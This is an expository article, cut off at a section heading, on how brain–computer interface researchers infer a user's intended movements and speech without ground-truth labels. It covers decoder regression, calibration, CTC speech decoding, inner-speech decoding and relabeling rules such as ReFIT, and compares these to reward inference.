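# Inferring what a user intends when no ground-truth labels of intent exist

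## Why a user's intention cannot be observed

A brain–computer interface (BCI) records a person's brain activity and uses a function called a decoder to turn it into device commands, such as a cursor velocity. People with paralysis have used BCIs to move computer cursors, steer robotic arms, type and speak. Researchers fit a decoder to its user from examples that pair neural activity with what the person was trying to do at that moment. Electrodes record the neural activity, but no instrument measures what the person was trying to do, so researchers use an assumed intention, which they attribute to the user. Reward inference, the part of machine learning that tries to use people's behavior to work out what they want, has the same problem because its data include only the behavior.

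### From electrodes to a moving cursor

In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues (2025) analyzed 73 of the sessions that T5, a participant in the BrainGate2 clinical trial, completed over five years. T5 was 69 and had a spinal cord injury in the neck. He could speak and move his head, but most of his muscles had only traces of movement left. To steer a cursor, he attempted to move his hand as though it were on a joystick.

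Two silicon arrays with 96 electrodes each sat in the part of his motor cortex that controls the hand. When a neuron near an electrode fires, the voltage there briefly spikes, and software counts an event each time the voltage crosses a threshold of −4.5 times its root-mean-square size. The software adds up these events in bins of 20 milliseconds and smooths the result, which gives 192 firing rates fifty times a second. A linear decoder multiplies each rate by one weight for horizontal movement and another for vertical movement, and the two sums become the cursor's velocity:

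v = D n

Here n is the list of 192 firing rates, with each channel's average subtracted, D is the table of weights, and v is the velocity. T5 watched the cursor and corrected its course, so each new attempt depended on what the decoder had just done. *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes much the same process across the field, with wider bins of 30 to 100 milliseconds and, in many recent systems, a neural network instead of the weighted sum.

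A weighted sum can work because many neurons in motor cortex fire at a rate that depends on the direction of movement. In the monkey experiments that *Vectorial principles of sensorimotor decoding* describes, an animal moved a handle from a central light to one of eight lights around it. About 75% of the cells active during these movements varied in an orderly way with direction. Each fired most for one direction, its "preferred" one, and less and less as the movement pointed further away from it. The standard summary of this pattern is the cosine tuning curve, which Wilson and colleagues write as

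x = b₀ + a cos(θₚ − θ)

where x is the firing rate, b₀ the baseline, a the depth of modulation, θₚ the preferred direction and θ the direction of the movement. The same curve has a second form:

x = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ, with b₁ = a cos θₚ and b₂ = a sin θₚ

Since cos θ and sin θ are the horizontal and vertical parts of a velocity of length one, the firing rate is a linear function of velocity. One such equation per channel, with the baselines taken off, makes up the encoding model, the assumed relation that runs from intention to neural activity:

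n = A v* + noise

Each row of A holds one channel's b₁ and b₂, and v* is the user's intended velocity. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2016) simulate BCI users with this model in *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning*. They use it because decoders based on it have worked well, but they do not consider it a true account of motor cortex.

### The missing term

Fitting D is ordinary regression. One looks for the weights that make the squared error ‖v* − D n‖², summed over all the time bins, as small as possible. The answer is

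D = (Σ v* nᵀ)(Σ n nᵀ)⁻¹

The second factor describes how the channels vary together and can be computed from the recordings. The first factor pairs the firing in each bin with the velocity the user intended in that bin, so the decoder cannot be computed without v*. Estimating A instead of D also requires v*.

Asking the user cannot supply the missing labels. T5 could have named the button he was heading for, but the regression requires a velocity for every 20-millisecond bin, or 3,000 a minute, and nobody can report attempted movements at that rate.

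So researchers use something they can observe in place of v*. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls* (2025), a computer moved the cursor while participant JJ attempted to move his thumb or index finger as if steering it with a game controller's stick. The researchers trained the decoder to predict the cursor's velocity. Once the user has control, the cursor's movement is a poor label because it is the decoder's output, including its errors. Willett, Young and colleagues (2019) point out in *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* that researchers must then estimate the intended movement at each time step. Wilson and colleagues use the straight line from the cursor to the target when they measure how the neural code changes. They call this line the ground truth, though they know for certain only where the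 cursor and the target were.

The same substitution affects how researchers measure accuracy. *Long-term performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in 14 BrainGate clinical trial participants* (Hahn, Stein and colleagues, 2025) defines "movement intention" as a unit vector from the cursor to the target. The part of the decoder's output along that vector counts as signal, the rest counts as noise, and the score is the ratio of signal to noise. Eleven of the 14 arrays generally stayed above 1 for as long as the participant was in the study. But if a participant briefly aimed somewhere else or stopped paying attention, the score would count the difference as decoding noise. Able-bodied people using a computer mouse averaged 6.29 on the same measure, so even their movements did not point exactly at the target.

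An example with one neuron shows how much a decoder depends on its labels. If the neuron has a baseline of 10 spikes per second, a modulation of 5 and a preferred direction to the right, it produces 15 spikes per second when the user attempts to go right, 5 for left and 10 for up or down. (This neuron alone can't distinguish up from down, which is one reason a decoder needs many neurons.) If the researchers' labels are all a quarter turn out, they mark rightward attempts "up", upward attempts "left", leftward attempts "down" and downward attempts "right". The regression then finds 15 spikes per second for "up", 5 for "down" and 10 for the other two. The fitted baseline and modulation are still correct, but the fitted preferred direction is up instead of right, so a decoder with this fit will send the cursor up when the user attempts to go right. The quality of the fit doesn't reveal the mistake,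 because the curve still passes through every point exactly.

An error that affects only some directions distorts the fit less and is visible in the data. If the researchers mislabel only the rightward attempts as "up", and the user makes equally many attempts in each direction, the fitted preferred direction turns by only about 11 degrees. The "up" label then covers readings of both 15 and 10, so no curve can pass through both.

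### Hand movement as a stand-in

Even experiments with able-bodied animals have to assume what the animal intends. A sensor records the velocity of a monkey's hand, and the regression uses that velocity as v*. Merel and colleagues state the assumption: "implicitly, we assume the overt movements reflect *intention*".

It is often reasonable to assume that people's actions match their intentions, but the assumption sometimes fails. In *I Meant to Do That*, Horowitz and Patton (2015) studied reaches that an unexpected force pushed off course, so that the hand plainly did not follow the path the person intended. They recovered the intended path by inverting a model of how the nervous system controls the arm. To test the result, they reasoned that people cannot change their intention before they feel the push, so the recovered path should stay straight for at least the first 120 milliseconds.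 It did, although the test depends on the assumption that people intend to move in a straight line.

Neural activity may also differ between intending a movement and making it. In *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface*, two macaques drove a robotic platform, sometimes with a joystick and sometimes with brain activity alone. Some neurons responded very differently in the two modes. For those neurons, a relation fitted to joystick movements would be wrong under brain control.

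The animal may also be mistaken about the device. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* assumes that a monkey aims straight at the target according to its own internal model of how neural activity moves the cursor. That model may not match the real mapping, so the cursor can veer off even when the monkey's aim is correct under its internal model.

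Researchers cannot record the movements that a person with paralysis intends but cannot make. In *Stability of motor representations after paralysis*, participant NS attempted to bend one finger at a time, as though pressing a key. Her fingers did not move, but the attempts produced distinct patterns of neural activity, and the researchers trained a classifier to tell the fingers apart. They labeled each attempt with the finger named in a text cue on a screen, so they had to assume that she was trying to bend that finger.

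### Three things called intention

So far "intention" has meant a velocity. It can also mean a goal or a preference, and a method that infers one of the three does not necessarily infer the others. Suppose a user is typing the word "tea" with a cursor. The momentary command is "move left", which lasts a fraction of a second. The immediate goal is to reach the T key, and the longer-term goal is to type the whole word. The preference is for tea over coffee, or over saying nothing.

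Commands, the keys a person wants to reach, and their reasons for typing do not correspond one to one. A leftward command fits every key on the left of the screen, and reaching one key takes a series of different commands. A person may type "tea" because they are thirsty or because it answers a crossword clue.

Experiments with monkeys can separate the movement command from the goal. When a barrier blocks the direct path, the hand must first move away from its target. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from a maze task in which 79% of trials contained barriers or distractors. It decoded the goal once from a brief window of neural activity and left the movement to a simulated robot arm with cameras. The robot completed 77% of its grasps when the goal came from premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements, and 53% when it came from primary motor cortex, which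 is closer to the execution of movement. When the researchers swapped in activity from a trial with a different goal, the robot's behavior changed to match. The recordings therefore contain some information about the goal that is separate from the command, although this comparison comes from a single session with one monkey. Knowing the goal can also help decode the movement. *A Real-Time Brain-Machine Interface Combining Motor Target and Trajectory Intent* decoded the target before the movement began and then used it to help decode the path, and the combination was more accurate than either stage alone.

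In all this work, the researchers assume in advance what the subject wants: the monkey wants its reward, and the participant wants to do the task. Merel and colleagues treat the task's objective as the user's own because someone has explained the task to the user or trained the animal on it. That reasoning doesn't apply at home, where nobody sets the user a task.

### One formula for both problems

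Reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn rewards, has terms for describing how preferences, goals and commands fit together. A state is the situation in which someone makes a choice, and an action is what they do in it. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A reward is a number representing how much someone wants an outcome or action, and a reward function assigns those numbers.

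A BCI contains two policies. The user's policy maps the target and the cursor's visible position to an attempted movement. Willett and colleagues model it as a push toward the target plus a braking term that grows with speed, both based on slightly delayed vision. Merel and colleagues describe the decoder as a policy too, one that maps the neural activity and the device's current position to the device's next movement. The decoder has no access to the target, so it has to rely on the neural activity.

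A reward function can generate a policy, and some BCI researchers get their labels this way. In *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling*, they chose a goal for the task, a model of how the cursor moves and a cost function (a reward function with the sign reversed), and used these to calculate the velocity that a monkey ought to intend at each moment. They tried two versions, one fitted to the monkey's natural cursor movements and one in which the monkey's command sets the velocity immediately. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from a person's actions and looks for the reward function that would explain them.

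Both directions depend on the same quantity:

P(signal | goal, human model)

The likelihood is the probability of seeing a certain signal from a person who has a certain goal, given a rule for how people turn goals into signals. That rule is the human model. Multiplying the likelihood by how probable each goal was beforehand, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the probability of each goal given the signal. For a brain-computer interface that controls a cursor, Willett and colleagues write one human model as f = E(g − p) + noise, where the firing rates f depend on the distance and direction from the cursor p to the target g. Wilson and colleagues instead use the cursor's position and velocity as the signal, and ask how probable these are for each place on the screen where the target might be. In inverse reinforcement learning, the signal is a choice or an action,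 and a reward function replaces the goal. The human model is often a noisy-choice rule, under which people usually but not always pick what they value most.

In each case the researcher supplies the human model. For example, suppose the neuron from earlier fires at 15 spikes per second, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5, and the target is either to the right or above. If the neuron prefers rightward movement in the human model, the model predicts 15 spikes per second for a target on the right and 10 for a target above, so the reading favors "right" by about 1.6 to 1. If the human model contains the quarter-turn error, the same reading favors "above" by the same odds. Ten independent readings of 15 raise the odds to about 150 to 1, for "right" under the first model and "above" under the second. More readings of this kind increase confidence in each answer without showing which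 model is correct.

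## Telling the user what to intend

The most direct way to get labels is to choose the intention in advance and ask the user to adopt it. To calibrate a cursor decoder (fit it to one user), researchers show a target on a screen and ask the user to attempt or imagine moving toward it. The software stores each time bin of neural activity with the target's direction, then shows another target. Once it has enough examples, it runs the regression with the stored directions in place of v*. To calibrate a speech decoder, researchers show a word or sentence, the user attempts to say it, and the text becomes the label.

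Brandman, Hosman and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid calibration of an intracortical brain–computer interface for people with tetraplegia*, calibrated cursors for three people, using eight targets in a ring around a central one. Every 20 milliseconds, their software paired 40 measurements of neural activity with an arrow of length one pointing from the cursor to the target, on the assumption that the user meant to go straight there. The arrow doesn't represent speed, because its length is the same whether the user is crossing the screen or slowing down to hold the cursor on the target for the required 300 milliseconds.

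### Following the instructions

These labels are correct only if the user does what the researchers asked, starts on time and keeps paying attention. Before T5 first tried to control a cursor, Brandman and colleagues read him instructions to think about moving his hand, arm or finger toward the target, to keep trying even if the cursor went the wrong way, and to attempt one continuous movement instead of many short ones. About a minute into the first run, T5 asked, "when should I start?" He had not realized that he should already be attempting movements, so the target directions for that minute did not describe what he was trying to do. The researchers stopped the run, reminded him of the instructions and began again. A person who could not speak would have found it harder to alert them.

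A user who understands the task may still start late. If each trial lasts two seconds and the user starts half a second after the target appears, the neuron from earlier fires at its baseline in a quarter of the labeled bins, whatever the target's direction. This lowers the fitted modulation from 5 to 3.75 spikes per second, but the fitted preferred direction is still correct.

Many experiments include a signal to start. In one task from *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025), a word appeared above a red square, and participants waited until the square turned green and the word disappeared. Participant T16's neural activity peaked two to four seconds after the signal when she attempted to speak aloud, but much earlier when she mimed or imagined the word. No single time window would have suited all three behaviors, so the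 researchers searched for the best half-second for each.

The cue also doesn't determine how the user carries out the instruction. T5 tried six ways of imagining cursor control, including moving a joystick, stirring a pot and rolling a trackball. He gained control with each within about a minute, after a fresh calibration each time. In one session, Kunz and colleagues asked participant T15 to imagine moving his mouth to form words. He told them afterward that he had also imagined hearing the words in a well-known actor's voice. The text labels were the same either way, so the researchers needed his report to learn what he had done.

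### Open-loop and closed-loop calibration

Calibration also assumes that the user's neural activity will be the same in real use. In open-loop calibration, the computer moves the cursor to each target while the user imagines controlling it. In closed-loop calibration, the user controls the cursor through a preliminary decoder, sees its mistakes and tries to correct them. If seeing and correcting mistakes changes the neural activity, a decoder fitted to open-loop data will be slightly wrong from the moment the user takes control.

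Simply comparing the two kinds of decoder is a poor test of this, because researchers usually collect closed-loop data later and add them to what they already have, which gives the closed-loop decoder more data and more recent data. In *Advantages of closed-loop calibration in intracortical brain-computer interfaces for people with tetraplegia*, Jarosiewicz, Masse and colleagues (2013) removed both advantages. Two participants moved a cursor from the center of the screen to a target and back, switching between decoders with the same amount of calibration data and the same delay between calibration and testing. The participants controlled the cursor better with the closed-loop decoder, and its fitted relation between firing rate and direction was stronger and more accurate. More data and more recent data improved the closed-loop decoder further.

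So for these two people, activity during open-loop calibration differed from activity during use. The review *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* goes further and concludes that decoders that adapt during use will better represent the user's intent. But Jarosiewicz and colleagues measured control and fit, and had no record of intent to compare them with. Researchers also have to estimate intended movements when they use closed-loop data, for example by rotating the recorded velocities toward the target.

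Closed-loop calibration needs an initial decoder. Brandman and colleagues' older routine produced one from two minutes of open-loop data, then refined it over nine minutes of closed-loop control while the computer gradually reduced its assistance. Their faster routine started with a decoder that kept the cursor still regardless of neural activity. The user still tried to reach the target, so the software could collect labels from the start. It used them to fit a decoder within two to five seconds, then refitted it every few seconds.

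After the false start, T5 reached his first target in 37 seconds. T5 stopped getting faster at reaching targets after about 43 seconds of calibration, T10 after 100 and T8 after 136. The software helped T8 for the first minute by removing 80% of any sideways movement. The researchers then measured how fast the participants could select squares on a grid. The median was 1.1 bits per second after the short routine and 1.3 after the long one. On a grid of 36 squares, that is about 13 and 15 selections a minute, after subtracting wrong selections from correct ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with three participants the study could easily have missed a modest one.

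Frequent refitting may not explain the time saved. When T10 had one minute of open-loop and two minutes of closed-loop calibration with each method, refitting every few seconds gave no significant advantage over keeping the decoder fixed during the closed-loop part. The older routine probably collected more data than it needed.

In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026), T15 regained cursor control in an average of 0.8 minutes each day with a neural-network decoder, compared with 2.0 minutes with a linear one. He still spent about nine minutes a day on calibration in total.

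Calibration can also differ from use because researchers usually cue speech and gestures separately, while people often gesture as they talk. In *Simultaneous speech and gesture decoding for multimodal communication in paralysis*, participants controlled an avatar by attempting both at once. Training on both separate and simultaneous attempts improved decoding in each situation.

### Sounds without timings

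The direction label for a cursor changes little during a trial, so a late start does limited damage. In a sentence, the correct label changes several times a second. If the cue is "tea", a pronunciation dictionary gives the sounds T and EE in order. When a person cannot speak intelligibly, no usable sound recording shows when each attempt began. Kunz and colleagues give this as their reason for training with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs the sequence of sounds but not their times.

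At each time step, a neural network gives a probability to every sound and to a "blank", meaning no new sound. An alignment picks one of these options at each step. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns an alignment into a sequence of sounds, so both "T, T, EE" and "T, blank, EE" become "T, EE". A blank between two identical sounds, such as the two K sounds in "book cover", keeps them from merging into one.

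Suppose that there are three time steps and the network produces these probabilities:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| EE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Blank | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Five alignments produce "tea". The probability of each is the product of its three entries:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| T, T, EE | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| T, EE, EE | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168 |
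| T, blank, EE | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126 |
| T, EE, blank | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 |
| blank, T, EE | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 |

They add up to 0.531, which is the probability that the network gives to the cued word. In general,

P(sounds | neural activity) = Σₐ Πₜ pₜ(aₜ)

where a is an alignment that produces the cued sounds, aₜ is its symbol at step t, and pₜ is the network's probability for that symbol. Training adjusts the network to make this sum larger, usually by minimizing its negative logarithm (here 0.63). The number of alignments grows quickly. Ten sounds spread over 25 steps have more than three billion if no sound directly follows itself, but an algorithm can compute the sum step by step without listing them.

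The sum also determines what the network learns about timing. Alignments with EE at step 2 make up 41% of the total of 0.531, those with T 36%, and those with a blank 24%. The network's probabilities for that step were 40%, 30% and 30%, so training will raise the probability of T and lower that of the blank. CTC then recalculates the percentages with the updated network. It takes the sounds from the cue, assuming the user intended them, and infers their timings as pseudo-labels.

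Many possible timings fit a single word, but a large set of sentences narrows them down, because the network scores best when the same neural pattern can account for the T in "tea", "seat" and "water". CTC cannot correct a mistake in the sequence, however. If the user skips a word, every alignment still includes that word's sounds, and CTC will assign them to unrelated neural activity.

### Labels for text and for a voice

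Researchers usually score speech decoders by word error rate, the number of words they would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported an error rate of 9.1% with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8% with 125,000. The participant, who had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), attempted to speak cued sentences at 62 words per minute.

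A language model, which estimates how likely a sequence of words is, accounts for part of that accuracy. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that the decoder got 19.7% of speech sounds wrong when the participant vocalized, before the language model was applied. In *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, Khanday (2026) trained a decoder without an external language model on recordings from a person with ALS. It got 23.8% of characters wrong, mostly because it put word boundaries in the wrong place. A language model can help a decoder produce a correct sentence from partly wrong sounds, but it will also favor what people usually say over an unusual sentence that the user intended.

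Accuracy has improved a great deal since 2023. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes T15, who has ALS and whose speech strangers cannot understand. He began by copying 213 sentences from a screen in 30 minutes, after which the neuroprosthesis had a word error rate of 0.44% with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day, after 260 more sentences, the error rate was 9.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary, and further training reduced it to 2.5%.

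Ordinary conversation has no cued sentence to compare with the decoder's output. The 2024 team established what T15 had meant to say in 925 of his 1,189 early conversational sentences by asking him, considering the context and examining the decoder's probabilities for each sound. The error rate on those sentences was 3.7%. The decoder's probabilities are not independent evidence of what he meant, because they come from the system under test. In one session the researchers checked all 43 sentences with T15, and the error rate was 2.5%.

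By 2026, T15 had used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours. The 2026 study trained its decoder on copied sentences and on sentences from daily life that T15 had confirmed as correct. Other methods skip the confirmation and train on the language model's best guess. Word accuracy reached 99.2% on copied sentences, but only 53% of the 183,060 sentences he produced in daily life were completely correct before editing. He corrected another 13% and rated 26% as mostly correct.

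These figures are not directly comparable, because a single wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. T15's sentences averaged about 11 words. If 99.2% of words were correct and errors were random, about 92% of such sentences would have no errors, so sentence length explains only a small part of the gap. T15 also came to prefer mouthing words silently, which was faster and took less effort. In copying tests, however, silent speech was 96.5% accurate, compared with more than 99% for vocalized speech. At 96.5%, about 68% of 11-word sentences would have no errors. The remaining difference may come from tiredness, longer utterances, unfamiliar topics and the less accurate decoder he used for most of the study. Whatever the causes, a test on cued sentences overestimated how well the system would work when he chose his own words.

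Training a decoder to produce a voice requires knowing what the audio should be at each moment, not just the sequence of sounds. Kaylo Littlejohn, Cheol Jun Cho and their colleagues worked with a woman who could not vocalize. She silently attempted sentences shown on a screen, and the researchers used text-to-speech software to generate audio of what she would have said, which served as the label, as Marni Ellery explains in an article for the University of California. The system reached 47.5 words per minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words and began producing speech about a second after it detected an attempt. However, the test sentences had each appeared in the training data about seven times on average, so the result is weak evidence of how well the system would handle new sentences.

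*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a decoder that also had no intelligible speech to train on. The participant, a man with ALS, attempted cued sentences at his own pace. The decoder let him hear a synthesized voice as he tried to speak, change its intonation and sing short melodies. Written cues usually leave out intonation, which is part of what a speaker intends.

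### Words the user does not mean to send

Someone who copies a sentence from a screen is trying to say all of it, so the training data contain no examples of words that the user has in mind but wants to keep private. The decoder may not learn to distinguish these from words the user wants to say. Kunz and colleagues investigated this with four participants who attempted, mimed, imagined, heard and silently read the same seven words. Each word produced similar patterns of activity in motor cortex in all these conditions, though the patterns were usually weaker when the participants did not attempt to speak. For participant T12, a classifier identified 98% of the words she attempted aloud and 73% of those she imagined saying, compared with 14% expected by chance.

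Cued inner speech is harder to label than cued movement because reading and listening also produce such patterns. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brain-to-Language Decoding* that researchers have to distinguish the cue from the content they want to decode. If the word is on the screen while the user imagines saying it, a decoder might succeed by detecting that the user is reading. Kunz and colleagues reduced that risk in their single-word task by removing the word before the signal to start.

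They also decoded whole imagined sentences in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, three participants had word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. With 125,000 words, the two participants tested had rates between 26% and 54%. They trained those decoders on cued inner speech as well as attempted speech. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined sentences, so a device trained in the usual way could in principle pick up some of its user's inner speech.

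Private inner speech comes without a cue, so the researchers had to design tasks in which they could predict what people would say to themselves. T12 memorized three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions, with no instructions about how to remember them. While she waited to move, the researchers could decode each arrow's direction from a speech area of motor cortex. They could not when she remembered a single arrow or a three-line drawing, even though her hand made similar movements. This suggests that she remembered the three arrows by silently repeating words such as "up, right, up". When the researchers later asked her to use either a verbal or a visual strategy, the verbal one produced the stronger signal. T16 showed a weaker effect, and only once she had begun to respond.

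In another task, T15 and T16 counted colored shapes on a screen. The decoder's language model allowed only numbers and did not favor any order, yet the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. The same analysis of cued sentences found no such trend. Kunz and colleagues also asked participants to think about things like a favorite film quote. The decoder produced more words during these prompts than when participants tried to clear their minds, but most of its output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish the decoded sentences because they could not tell whether they matched what the participants had been thinking.

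Neural activity contains information about whether a person is trying to speak. When the researchers mixed attempted and imagined words at random, the average activity differed between the two, even in T17, who could move only his eyes and so behaved identically in both cases. They then trained a decoder with the usual labels for attempted sentences and the label "silence" for imagined ones. In tests on recorded data, it decoded attempted speech as well as before and produced very little during imagined speech. However, the imagined sentences were cued, so it is uncertain how well this training would prevent output from spontaneous thoughts.

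The "silence" label also assumes that the user wants to send attempted speech and keep imagined speech private. The three participants who used the inner-speech decoder preferred inner speech because it took less effort, so for them that assumption would often be wrong. A decoder for inner speech needs another sign that the user wants to communicate. Kunz and colleagues had T12 think of a keyword to unlock the system, which correctly detected the keyword or its absence 98.75% of the time.

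## Relabelling movements with an assumed aim

In closed-loop calibration, the cursor's recorded velocity is a bad label if the decoder is poor, because the cursor doesn't move as the user intended. Suppose the cursor is at (0, 0) and the target is at (3, 4), measured in cm. The user tries to go straight to the target, but the decoder moves the cursor directly to the right at 6 cm per second. The recorded velocity, (6, 0), is 53 degrees away from the intended direction.

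Training a new decoder on the recorded velocities would also reproduce the old one's mistakes. If the old decoder, D₀, turned each reading of neural activity n into the velocity D₀n, the regression gives

D = (Σ D₀ n nᵀ)(Σ n nᵀ)⁻¹ = D₀

Researchers replace each recorded velocity with the one they think the user intended. They know where the target was during calibration, and they assume the user was trying to reach it. Merel and colleagues analyze this kind of training as imitation learning, in which the decoder learns to copy the movements an ideal user would make. In everyday use, researchers don't know the target, so Wilson and colleagues have to infer it.

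### ReFIT and position error

The best-known rule for replacing the labels comes from Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012), in *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*. They called their decoder ReFIT, short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained". While the cursor is away from the target, the software rotates each recorded velocity until it points at the target, but keeps its speed. While the cursor is on the target, the software sets the velocity to zero, because the monkeys in the experiment had to hold the cursor there for half a second to earn a reward. With g for the target's position, p for the cursor's and v for the recorded velocity, the label is

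v* = ‖v‖ (g − p) / ‖g − p‖ away from the target, and v* = 0 on it

In the example, the target is 5 cm away, so the arrow of length one pointing at it is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying by the recorded speed of 6 gives a label of (3.6, 4.8). Gilja and colleagues assumed a direct path because arm movements look direct and because moving directly is a good way to earn rewards.

ReFIT corrects the direction but takes the speed from the decoder that the researchers want to replace. If that decoder had moved the cursor at 1 cm per second while the user tried just as hard, the label would have been (0.6, 0.8). If it had sent the cursor directly away from the target at 6 cm per second, the label would still have been (3.6, 4.8). *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* objects that the decoder's speeds may also be wrong, because its parameters are still changing during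 calibration.

A simpler rule ignores the recorded velocity. The position error is the vector from the cursor to the target:

v* = g − p

In the example this is (3, 4) in centimeters, and researchers have to choose a scale to turn it into a velocity. The label shrinks as the cursor approaches the center of the target, so holding still needs no separate rule. It also implies that the user tries to move twice as fast when the target is 10 cm away as when it is 5 cm away.

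Gilja and colleagues compare their substitute with others that earlier researchers had tried. In one study, people with paralysis tried to follow a second cursor that moved to the target automatically, and that cursor's velocity became the label. Another decoder used the average of the decoded position and the target's position as its label. A third method took its labels from a smoothed version of the decoder's own output, without using the target. This method slowed the decline of one monkey's performance over 29 days but never improved on the starting level. Gilja and colleagues suggest that errors in the first fit carried over into later ones, as the equation above would predict.

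### Choosing a cost for the user

Optimal feedback control derives both the direction and the speed of the label from a cost that the researchers assume the user keeps as low as possible. In *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design*, the cost is

J = Σₜ ‖dₜ − d*‖² + w_v‖vₜ‖² + w_r‖uₜ‖²

where d is the cursor's position, d* the target's position, v the cursor's velocity and u the user's command. The first term penalizes distance from the target, the second penalizes movement, so that the cursor stops when it arrives, and the third penalizes large commands. The weights w_v and w_r determine how much stopping and effort matter compared with distance. When the cursor responds linearly to commands, the solution is

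u = −L(x − x*)

Here x contains the cursor's position and velocity, x* contains the target's position and a velocity of zero, and L is a matrix calculated from the weights and from how the cursor moves.

A simple case shows where L comes from. Suppose that the command sets the velocity immediately and that w_v is zero. If the user always moves toward the target at L times the remaining distance e, that distance shrinks as e₀ exp(−Lt), where e₀ is the distance at the start. Adding up the cost over time gives

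J = e₀² (1 + w_r L²) / 2L

which is smallest when L = 1/√w_r. A heavier penalty on effort therefore means a slower user. If w_r is about 1.56 (in seconds squared), L is 0.8 per second, the user covers 55% of the remaining distance each second, and the label in the example is 0.8 × (3, 4) = (2.4, 3.2).

| Rule | Label | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded velocity | (6, 0) | 6 cm/s |
| ReFIT | (3.6, 4.8) | 6 cm/s |
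| Position error | (3, 4) | 5 cm |
| Optimal feedback control, L = 0.8 per second | (2.4, 3.2) | 4 cm/s |

The labels from ReFIT, position error and this version of optimal control all point at the target and differ only in magnitude, but the ratio between their magnitudes changes during a movement. If the target were half a centimeter away in the same direction and the decoded velocity were still (6, 0), the ReFIT label would remain at 6 cm per second until the cursor touched the target, while the optimal-control label would be 0.4.

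Optimal control can also produce labels that do not point at the target. In the "naturalistic" version, which the researchers fitted to the monkey's own cursor movements, the intended velocity turned toward the target gradually. If such a label kept half of the current velocity and added the push from before, it would be (3, 0) + (2.4, 3.2) = (5.4, 3.2), about 22 degrees off the straight line to the target. The researchers compared this version with the one in which commands take effect immediately over 18 sessions with one monkey, which completed 21% more successful trials per minute and reached targets in 15% less time with immediate commands. They adopted the immediate version, although it models movement less realistically.

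### How people steer

ReFIT, position error and optimal control all start from an idea of how a user ought to steer. The piecewise-linear model of Willett and colleagues uses data from each person to estimate how they do it. It describes the user's command, c, as a push toward the target plus a brake:

c = f_targ(‖g − p̂‖) (g − p̂)/‖g − p̂‖ + f_vel(‖v̂‖) v̂/‖v̂‖

The function f_targ gives the strength of the push at each distance, and f_vel gives the strength of the brake at each speed, as a negative number. Both consist of straight segments whose heights the researchers fit to the data. The hats on p̂ and v̂ mark the user's own estimates of the cursor's position and velocity, which the user needs because vision is delayed and the cursor has already moved from where the user sees it.

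Neither the two functions nor the user's estimates are known at the start, so the fitting alternates between them. The software first sets the user's estimates to the delayed position and velocity, and finds the functions that best reproduce the decoder's output. It then uses these functions to work out which commands the user has issued since the last visible position, and updates the estimates accordingly. After five rounds, the software treats any remaining difference between the model and the decoder's output as noise.

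Data from three people in the BrainGate2 trial did not match the simpler rules. The participants' push weakened gradually as the cursor approached the target, then dropped more sharply when the cursor touched it. They kept making corrections while the cursor was on the target, where ReFIT sets the intention to zero. They also took the cursor's speed into account and braked to avoid overshooting. They pushed less hard with a faster decoder and braked more with one that was slower to change velocity.

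Because of the brake, even a user who wants to go straight to the target may issue a command that points elsewhere. Suppose the push in the example has a strength of 1 and the brake 0.3. The command is (0.6, 0.8) − (0.3, 0) = (0.3, 0.8), which points 16 degrees past the target, on the side away from the cursor's current heading, because the user is canceling the unwanted movement to the right. The naturalistic version of optimal control can also include a brake, but it uses the velocity that results from the command as its label, and that velocity still contains some of the unwanted movement.

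Even when the researchers fit the model to a person, they still assume that the person is aiming at the target they supplied. If a participant aimed at something else, the fit would treat most of the difference as noise. The model also requires a working decoder, because the researchers fit it to the decoder's output.

All the rules that use the displayed position have a further problem, because users may not aim from there. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* tested the simple account that monkeys aim from the last position they saw. The data did not support it, and fitted better with aiming from a position the animal predicts. If vision lags by a tenth of a second and the cursor in the example has been moving right at 6 cm per second, the user sees it 0.6 cm to the left of its true position. A user who aimed from there would be off by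 5 degrees, or by 19 degrees if the target were only 1 cm away in the same direction. Predicting the cursor's position well avoids most of this error, but a bad prediction may make it larger. Gilja and colleagues acknowledge that their decoder relies on the monkey's belief about the cursor matching the display, and that visual delays make this match inexact.

### Tests in monkeys

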